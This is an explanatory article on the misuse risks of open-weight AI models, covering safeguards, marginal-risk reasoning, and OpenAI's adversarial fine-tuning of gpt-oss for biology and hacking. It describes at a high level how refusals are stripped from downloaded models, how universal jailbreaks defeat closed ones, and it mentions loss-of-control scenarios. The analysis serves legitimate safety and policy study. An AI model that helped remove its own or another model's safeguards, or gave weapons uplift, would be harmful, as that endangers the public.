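# Coordination among AI developers on the misuse risks of open-weight models

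## What it means to publish a model's weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download such a model, run it and change it. Other developers sell access to their models but keep the weights private, and these models are called closed. Publishing weights makes AI cheaper and more private to use, and easier to study. It also ends the developer's control over the model, and some of the people who download a capable model may want help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Developers disagree about how serious that danger is and whether they should follow common limits on what they publish.

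### What a downloader can do

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists of a fairly short program and a vast table of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's outputs. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has nearly three trillion weights, as Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the result of that training for free.

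A user of a closed model sends text to the developer's computers and receives text back. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, but only on the developer's machines and under its rules. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware without an internet connection, and the developer does not learn what they use it for. They can also examine the model's internal workings, fine-tune it for any purpose, and share the altered copy.

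Hardware only partly limits who can misuse open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, argues that misuse of the largest models is mainly within reach of well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. But Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters (another word for weights), runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*. People without such machines can rent them or use a copy that another company hosts.

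### Open weights, open source and staged access

Companies and newspapers often call open-weight models "open source". Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it. For an AI model, the equivalent would include the training data and training code, which would let an outsider study how the model was made or rebuild it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for releases that include these and uses "open weights" for everything that people can merely download and run. Few prominent models meet the stricter standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of its training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition.

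Licences vary too, and some forbid particular uses, but they are a weak barrier. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly built on the models anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites this episode to show why possession of the weights matters more than the legal terms attached. The distinction between open-weight and open-source models therefore changes little for misuse, because both involve releasing the weights.

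Several arrangements fall between a fully private model and a fully open one. A developer may offer a model only through its own app, through an API (an interface that customers' programs send requests to), or through an API that also permits fine-tuning. All of these count as closed because the developer does not release the weights.

Staged access is a way of moving along that scale. Z.ai used it for GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the model's potential for harm as well as good. The company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Moonshot AI sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, for about two weeks before it put the weights on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model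 weights*, 2026). A developer can fix what testers find or call off the release only until the weights are published.

### Which safeguards survive publication

Developers worry most about catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause mass harm, especially through biological attacks or large cyberattacks. Fraud and fake videos are more common, but a society can withstand a good deal of both and adjust. It may have no chance to adjust after a single successful biological attack. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm, and the developer of a closed model can layer several of them.

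The developer's first safeguard is to train the model to decline dangerous requests. Because this training alters the weights, every downloaded copy includes the refusals, but someone determined to remove them can do so. Researchers at Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models against a range of tampering methods and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). Removal once took time and deep expertise, but it has become far more accessible in recent months, according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can remove a model's refusals and republish it, after which ordinary users need only download the result.

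Filters are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic, the American developer of the closed Claude models, automatically screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can switch the filter off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* nonetheless recommends publishing one, because it still prevents accidents, stops unsophisticated users and gives honest businesses a filter to build on.

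Monitoring and account bans lose even more of their effect once weights are published. Monitoring lets a developer notice suspicious patterns across requests that look innocent individually, and then close the account responsible. Both measures depend on requests passing through the developer's own systems. Z.ai can police its own service, but as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* observes, that protection is gone as soon as someone runs the weights elsewhere. The developer then has no account to close and usually no way to detect misuse.

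A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but doing so permanently gives up its last resort, which is to withdraw the model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the vulnerabilities found that way minor. Whatever the order's merits, Anthropic could carry it out only because it had not published the models' weights. When a model has been published, Hugging Face and similar sites can delete their copies, which puts off casual users, and the developer can offer a safer replacement in the hope that people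 switch, but neither step removes the copies on private drives.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, is one safeguard that does survive reasonably well. In joint research by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this proved more than ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. But a user can still supply the missing information in a document, and nobody yet knows precisely which training material produces which abilities. Moonshot AI's experience suggests that the benefit may be modest in practice. The company says it removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the published model solved 81% of tasks, against 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for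 the older Kimi K3, so the removal undid only a small part of the new model's improvement.

Closed models can also be misused. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across a broad range of requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to them. Thieves might also steal a closed model's weights, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case up to December 2025. A closed developer's advantage is that it can respond to a failure by patching the vulnerability, banning the user or shutting the model down.

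How much this matters depends on what the models can do and on what attackers could manage without them. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that they knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against reading that as proof of safety. The lack of known misuse is fair evidence about the models of that time, but rather poor evidence about stronger ones.

### What publication is good for

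Price is the most visible benefit. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model launched in October 2026 at $2 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Once the weights are public, other companies can host the same model and compete on price. Patience argues that open-weight models limit what closed developers can charge even where the open models win few customers. The savings are less certain for a business that runs a model itself. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, more than named any other challenge. The survey also found that open models reached production use less often than closed ones.

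Hospitals, law firms and others with sensitive records can run an open-weight model on their own premises and send nothing to a third party. Open-weight models can also work without a network connection. Mozilla describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone. Users can also adapt a model to needs that its developer neglected. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), published by People's Daily, gives the example of a version of Alibaba's Qwen model released in Singapore for the languages of Southeast Asia. People's Daily is Chinese state media and has an interest in promoting Chinese models.

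Publishing a model's weights gives researchers direct access that no API provides, which some research on how models work internally and how to make them safer requires. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about its model, and defenders of computer networks can adapt the model to their own systems without asking a supplier's permission.

Open weights also give users independence. Anthropic's customers lost two models in June 2026 because of a government order that had nothing to do with their own conduct. A company running a downloaded model does not face that risk because nobody can take the copy away, which is also what worries security officials. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest case for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Because a release is irreversible, no release policy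 can offer this independence without the security risk.

### Who publishes, and who holds back

At the end of 2026 most of the strongest open-weight models come from China: Moonshot AI's Kimi, DeepSeek's V4.1 series, Z.ai's GLM, Alibaba's Qwen and Xiaomi's MiMo. American companies also publish weights, and *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) singles out Nvidia's Nemotron models and Beam, from the start-up Reflection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their most capable models closed, although OpenAI published the weights of two smaller ones in August 2025. In October 2026 Meta released its strongest model, Muse Wonder, as a closed product, and three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open.

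Open-weight models are close to closed ones in capability. In September 2026, Mozilla put the capability lag, the time an open-weight model needs to match a closed one, at a little over four months. Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowed the gap further in late October, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its general index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison said it was the first time an open-weight model, or one about to be released as open-weight, had scored so high against the leaders.

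Abilities also pass between models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. This does not require access to the other model's weights. Nvidia's Nemotron models, for example, have long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models in their training. A closed model's customers receive its outputs too, so keeping its weights private does not fully keep its abilities private.

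All this weakens the position of any developer that holds back alone. As Özcan and colleagues point out, a company may judge its model too dangerous to publish, and a competitor may then publish an equally capable one after minimal evaluation. An attacker needs only one such model. The cautious company has meanwhile given up users and influence, and its restraint may provide only a few months of protection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing these risks as an area of mutual interest, because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them.

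## Marginal risk: what a release adds to what already exists

Withholding a model may protect nobody if people can already download an equally capable one. Developers and governments discuss this possibility in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk of misuse that a release adds to the risk already posed by existing models, tools and information. The baseline for this comparison is the world without the release, and most disputes about marginal risk are about which baseline to use.

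Absolute risk, by contrast, is the total. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are too rare to estimate the total well. But a percentage increase means little without the starting level. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

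### The framework of 2024

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a method. They borrowed from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how, and proposed six steps for analysing any one kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how it would happen, and who would attempt it with what resources.
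2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those existing risks and defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The team checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Research on biological weapons, for example, had shown that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that these studies, taken alone, could not show that open models had increased the danger, not that the studies were wrong.

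They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had free tools for the job, the team knew of no attacker who had succeeded at it with an open model, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users were fine-tuning open image models to depict particular individuals, non-experts could run the fine-tuned models on a laptop or phone, and victims had already come to harm.

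Kapoor and colleagues stated that their low rating for software flaws assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and improving models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. They also warned that their framework could not settle a release decision, because it offers no way to weigh added risk against added benefit and covers only harms that people have already identified.

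### The NTIA report, and what has happened since

In 2023 a US executive order told the Department of Commerce to report to the president on the benefits and risks of open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in 2024 and organised its discussion of danger around marginal risk. The report's chapter on weapons and cyberattacks, *Public Safety*, states that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It adds that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to produce the pathogen or chemical in a laboratory.

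NTIA called the marginal risk of cyberattacks from open-weight models unclear. It expected the risk to vary with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skill, and thought phishing might be the largest near-term concern. It also noted that researchers had not established how much easier it is to modify an open model for harm than to jailbreak a closed one. According to Longterm Wiki's *Open Source AI Safety*, NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them.

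NTIA's reading of the evidence was reasonable in mid-2024, but models have changed a great deal since. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, noted that several other models on the market outperformed expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, at the time the best public test of its kind. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by months, so it is no longer safe to assume, as NTIA could, that a leading open-weight model adds nothing to what a search engine already provides.

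The complaint about weak research has held up better. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. They nonetheless use marginal risk in their framework to decide how much testing a release needs. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that matches them needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs a simpler evaluation.

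### The case for release, premise by premise

Written out in full, the marginal argument for publishing a model runs as follows:

1. People who want to do harm can already get comparable help.
2. The release therefore adds little to the danger.
3. The benefits of the release are larger than this small addition.
4. The developer is therefore right to publish.

Comparable help counts as available only if an attacker can obtain it. A closed model may contain as much virology as an open one and still be less useful to a terrorist, because its safeguards are harder to get around. Those safeguards are imperfect, and Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed models are safe. The fair comparison is between a closed model that someone has tried hard to jailbreak and an open model that someone has tried hard to retrain for harm. A developer that compares the two models as released will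 understate what publication adds. OpenAI attempted a similar comparison before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

A further release can add risk even when comparable help already exists. According to Williams and colleagues, a bad actor gains nothing from one more unprotected model only if the actor knows that the other dangerous model exists, can easily switch to it, and gets no extra benefit from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, since models have different strengths and an attacker can give each the part of a task it does best. They were writing about companies that weaken safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones, but the conditions apply equally to publishing weights. For example, a famous company's release may bring a dangerous ability to the attention of people who had never heard of the obscure model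 that already had it.

The benefits of a release need to be measured against the same baseline as its risks. If a similar model is already free to download, an attacker gains little from the new one, and so does a hospital or a start-up. Compared with closed models, the release brings large benefits but also gives up most of the safeguards. A developer that measures the risks against existing open models and the benefits against closed ones counts the advantages of openness but leaves out the added risk.

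A release can add benefits without adding much risk. For example, a new open model may be cheaper to run, or much better at a neglected language, but no better at virology. Such a release easily passes the marginal risk test, and many releases are probably like this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, but notes that this depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. The decision is harder when a model's new abilities are themselves dangerous.

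Even when all the premises hold, they justify only one release, measured against one baseline. Different baselines can give the same model opposite verdicts.

### Four baselines

A developer can compare its model with what people could do using the internet before modern AI existed. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, OpenAI has defined a biological danger level as meaningful help to novices beyond the tools available in 2021. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to quantify such a comparison. Analysts break an attack into steps, estimate each step without language models from historical incidents and expert advice, and then estimate it again with language models. Because the baseline is fixed, the comparison shows how much danger AI has added in total. But almost every capable model will eventually exceed this baseline, and the comparison does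 not show whether withholding one particular model would help.

Existing open models are the baseline closest to an attacker's actual alternatives. They are also the easiest to check, because a developer can download a competitor's open model and test it as thoroughly as its own. But this baseline rises with every stronger release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other models can be informative, but rejects the comparison as a rule for deciding whether to publish weights, calling it "a slippery slope" that could easily lead to exponential growth in risk.

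**Existing closed models.** Closed models are on average more capable than open ones, so an open release looks less dangerous beside them if one ignores their safeguards. Outsiders have trouble judging those safeguards because companies keep some of them confidential. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six developers nonetheless allow for comparisons with competitors in their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

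The clauses differ a good deal. OpenAI's allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a highly dangerous model without comparable ones, but only after rigorous confirmation, with a public announcement, and while staying more protective than the competitor. Microsoft's called for measuring a new model against tools that include currently available open-weight models. Google DeepMind's let it adjust the security of its weights if comparable public models had weaker protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score for allowing competitors' risk to justify its own deployment decisions.

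A release still adds risk when a competitor is likely to publish an equally dangerous model within months. Developers may cite such a forecast to justify releasing a model more dangerous than anything now available, and the forecast is often plausible, given a capability lag of a little over four months. But the release brings the danger forward, which leaves defenders less time to fix software or improve screening. The competitor might also delay, remove dangerous material from its training data, or decide against publishing. The forecast can even be self-fulfilling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count their competitors' expected models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

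Developers often leave it unclear which of these comparisons they are making. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed their safety policies and found them inconsistent on whether the baseline includes the AI models already in use. So when a company says a model poses little marginal risk, it may mean little risk beyond that posed by a library and a search engine, or little beyond that posed by the most dangerous model already released.

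### How five small steps become a large one

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the best existing open model creates a 1% yearly chance of some catastrophe, and that a rule permits any release that raises the risk by up to a fifth over the best open model at the time. Five developers in turn each publish a model that uses the full allowance. Each release multiplies the risk by 1.2, so after five releases the yearly chance is about 2.5%. The table compares this with two other rules.

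| Releases so far | Up to 20% above the best open model | Up to 0.2 percentage points above the best open model | Up to 20% above the original level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 1.20% | 1.20% | 1.20% |
| 2 | 1.44% | 1.40% | 1.20% |
| 3 | 1.73% | 1.60% | 1.20% |
| 4 | 2.07% | 1.80% | 1.20% |
| 5 | 2.49% | 2.00% | 1.20% |

Stating the allowance in percentage points slows the growth in risk but does not stop it. Only the rule with a fixed starting level limits the total. The size of each step also matters, because under the first rule the fifth model would pass if the other four were released before it, but would fail if a developer went straight to it and raised the risk by 149% at once.

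Each developer in this example chose a 20% increase over the baseline left by earlier developers, and the 2.49% risk resulted from all their choices together. A company that publishes a more dangerous model raises the level of risk that the same rule permits for every other company, but a company that holds back does not lower that level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the result as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it. Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has also warned of "risk creep".

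A strict marginal-risk test can clear every developer, even when their combined risk is high. Meta's 2025 framework treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two published models could each enable the same attack, neither would count as critical, because the attack could still happen with the other. A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of disaster is 96% with two of them and 99.2% with all three, so each developer adds only about three percentage points to the risk from the other two.

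The commenter offered this arithmetic to show that one developer's contribution can be small, but it also shows why a small contribution is a poor excuse. *Marginal risk is BS* itself compares AI developers to a careless virus laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and other laboratories' carelessness would not excuse it. Williams and colleagues draw a parallel with asbestos. Suppose a worker is exposed at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

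### A defence of the marginal test

The marginal test nevertheless concerns a developer's own release, which is the one thing it controls. No company can recall another's weights. If a new model adds nothing to what attackers have, withholding it leaves them just as dangerous and deprives everyone else of the model. A rule that measures risk from a fixed baseline would still forbid the release, because earlier developers' models have already added all the risk the rule allows. That seems unfair to the later developer and doesn't protect potential victims.

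On this view, the escalation in the table comes from the increase permitted with each release, not from the comparison with existing models. If the permitted increase were zero, the risk would stay the same however many models were released. This is the best answer to the charge that the marginal test allows gradual escalation, and the arithmetic is correct. But zero tolerance is difficult to apply in practice, because tests cannot reliably tell a small increase from none. A model that is better at programming will also usually be somewhat better at hacking, so a developer at the open frontier that honestly applied zero tolerance would often have to keep its best model closed.

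Defenders can also object that the multiplication assumes other conditions stay the same. If companies that make DNA to order screen their customers better by the next release, the total risk may fall even as models improve. Tse and colleagues build this into their framework, in which whether a model is acceptable depends on how well the society that receives it can cope. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* similarly proposes judging both the model and the world it enters, and choosing "the most open option the evidence supports". *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments should demand confident evidence before restricting a general technology, because the alternative leaves everyone dependent on a few companies. It also claimed in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible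 advantages, which is much harder to defend now.

One advantage of gradual escalation is that it gives warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay by a writer who fears an AI takeover, expects AI to double the effectiveness of bioterrorism long before it multiplies it a thousandfold. The first AI-assisted attack would then probably kill very few people, and governments would react at once. The essay concedes the main weakness of this forecast, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI improves so fast that there may be no attempt while AI is still weak enough for an attack to serve as a warning. A second weakness is that a ban after the first attack would come too late to prevent the release of the weights that made it possible.

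The marginal-risk argument works for a single release decision but does not limit the total risk. A sensible rule would therefore use two baselines, comparing each release with what attackers already have and the accumulated risk with a fixed starting level. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly recommends that developers state their baseline and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Developers cannot reduce the risk from open-weight models by withdrawing them, so either defences have to improve or developers have to stop releasing models in time. Any limit on the total also has to apply to all developers, since any one of them could use up what remains.

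### Greenblatt's case for tolerating some dangerous releases

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, avoids the problem of the moving baseline by considering together all open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt compares a world that contains these models with one where nobody publishes them and closed models have good safeguards, and estimates that the open-weight models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of these expected deaths come from a small increase in the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. Greenblatt puts this increase at somewhat more than 0.1% a year, and stresses that it depends heavily on how many moderately competent bioterrorists exist.

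The estimate of 100,000 deaths a year is rough. A 0.1% annual chance of 30 million deaths gives an expected 30,000 a year, so reaching 100,000 takes a chance of about 0.3%, or a deadlier pandemic. In a comment on Greenblatt's post, Vasco Grilo calculated from the record since 1900 that epidemics and pandemics already kill about 2.4 million people a year on average, so the addition would be about 4%. Still, the estimate is useful for gauging the harm of releasing a model early on the grounds that others will release one anyway. If a competitor would release an equal model four months later, going first would cause about 33,000 additional deaths in expectation.

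Greenblatt values the yearly damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion, counting each life at $1 million to $10 million, and doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large. Such releases would therefore do more harm than good if judged on misuse and economics alone. But Greenblatt worries most about loss of control, in which far more capable AI systems take power from humans, and gives this roughly a 30% chance. Open-weight models may reduce that risk by giving outside researchers the direct access that some work on keeping AI under control requires, and by showing the public and governments what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths.

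Greenblatt still describes such a release as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, declines to campaign for it, and considers it an aggressive act for a company to decide on alone. Greenblatt advises people who fear an AI takeover only against campaigning to stop releases at this level, which would be politically damaging and probably mistaken. They should still, in Greenblatt's view, press companies to test honestly, keep their existing commitments and take precautions. Removing virology from the training data might cut the danger to a half or a third, by Greenblatt's guess, and much stricter screening of DNA orders could remove most of it at this level of ability.

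Greenblatt would come to oppose open weights at higher levels of capability. Releases would probably be harmful once models could speed up AI research substantially (for instance, by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast), copy themselves and survive without human help, or help experts develop new biological weapons. In June 2025 Greenblatt thought it somewhat unlikely that large companies or governments would want to publish models that capable. Because the capability lag is so short, Greenblatt's argument now depends heavily on that expectation.

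The claimed benefit for safety research is the most doubtful part of the case. One commenter found little sign that safety researchers had used the weights of DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models. They mostly worked with much smaller models, which become dangerous later and are cheaper to strip of biological knowledge. If so, developers could publish small models, withhold the largest, and keep most of the research benefit. Greenblatt replied that researchers would probably move to larger models as the tools improved, but saw a substantial chance that further open releases would hardly matter. Greenblatt also accepted that the benefits of open weights would shrink substantially if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models, which they could do without publishing anything. Tse and colleagues find no substantial evidence that openness directly increases the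 risk of loss of control, but this does not show that openness reduces it.

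## Testing for worst-case misuse before release

Worst-case testing estimates how dangerous a model becomes after a skilled adversary modifies it. Before release, the developer trains a copy of the model further for harmful use and tests that copy. How often an open-weight model refuses dangerous requests is poor evidence of its safety, because people who download the model can remove the refusals. On a set of long questions about biological threats, OpenAI's published gpt-oss model scored zero because it declined to answer, while a copy that OpenAI had trained further for harmful use outscored human experts.

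### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the tests addressed two questions. The first was whether an adversary could raise the larger of the two models to the "High" level in OpenAI's frontier safety framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The second was whether releasing that model would significantly advance what open models could do in hazardous biology.

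The team tested biology and cybersecurity. It left out the third danger in OpenAI's framework, AI that improves itself, because it thought gpt-oss was far below the High threshold in that area. It assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training tools, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this adversary, the team trained one copy of gpt-oss to comply with dangerous requests and to do better at biology tasks using a web browser, and another to solve hacking puzzles.

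For comparison, the team used OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. In the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to simulate a successful jailbreak. It also compared the biology results with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

The retrained gpt-oss did one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and worse on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a margin too small to matter. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests, on which the retrained model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than R1-0528. OpenAI also compared the biology scores with those of people:

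| Test | Human score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Knowledge that specialists rarely write down | 63% (80th percentile of experts), 80% (experts' consensus) | Between the two |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert) | Below |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile of experts) | Below |

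The model fell short on the two tests that required it to work out, in its own words, why a laboratory procedure had failed. OpenAI treated this as an important gap because someone following instructions for the first time is likely to make mistakes and need help finding them.

Retraining gpt-oss did little to improve its cybersecurity skills. The retrained copy scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and no model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so retraining had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Developers are already working to fix those weaknesses for ordinary customers, so the reassurance from these cybersecurity results was unlikely to last.

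OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after retraining. Wallace and colleagues thought the model might add slightly to the biological capability already public, and they say their findings contributed to the decision to release it.

The study probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead of rival open models, because the team did not retrain those models or give them the same tools. This error is on the cautious side, since it would overstate the risk that the release adds. But the study may also have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss itself could become. The team used a small, incomplete training dataset and fairly simple tools, and did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. A determined adversary might do better on all three.

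### Who sets the bar, and who else has tested

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel note that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for additional safety tests, but they object that the company measured it against a changing standard, under its own framework and without external oversight. That objection is right about the release decision but only partly right about the testing method. OpenAI showed an early draft to SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang, who made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent.

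The reviewers could advise, but OpenAI chose the threshold and decided whether the model had crossed it. One recommendation was to drop the test on published laboratory procedures from the criteria because it covered real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI rejected this, replying that removing the test would leave a major gap. This is a reasonable answer, but gpt-oss had failed to match experts on that test, so keeping it helped the model stay below the threshold. The same verdict would have been more convincing if an outside body had set the criteria.

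The public record of such testing is less complete for later releases. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have run tests and kept the results private. Z.ai finished safety evaluations of GLM-5.3 before publishing it in 2026, but a safety evaluation doesn't necessarily include retraining the model for harm. Moonshot AI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version trained on cyberattack material. The comparison shows the effect of removing that material, but not what an adversary could add to the published weights or how much the model helps with biology.

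Governments have begun to test open models too. In July 2026, the British and American AI institutes assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). For biology, OpenAI's study still appears to be the most detailed public account of worst-case testing by any developer of an open-weight model, though the model it tested is well over a year old.

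### From test scores to what people can do

Most of the evidence on biological misuse comes from models' answers to test questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Such tests are easy to repeat and allow comparisons between companies and over time. But a model can score well on them even if its user couldn't carry out the laboratory work.

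In uplift studies, researchers give some participants a model, leave others with ordinary resources, and compare what the two groups achieve. This measures the risk of misuse more directly than testing the model alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants, ran for short periods and usually assessed one model at a time. With so few people, one unusually able volunteer can change the result. The 2026 study examines novices working on biology tasks at a computer, but it doesn't test whether they could do the work in a laboratory.

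Scores have risen a lot since gpt-oss, and SecureBio now reports that the leading models have surpassed its human-expert baselines. Open-weight models lag the leading models by only a short time, so the best of them have probably passed many of those baselines too, and OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss fell short of experts would not apply to them.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, from the policy research organisation RAND, argues that AI models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. It bases this on examples of guidance that models gave. The examples are good evidence that the models contain relevant knowledge and will provide it, but weaker evidence that an untrained person could follow the guidance to the end. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, government institutes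 and developers now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern. Such a concern can be credible even when the probability of an attack is very uncertain.

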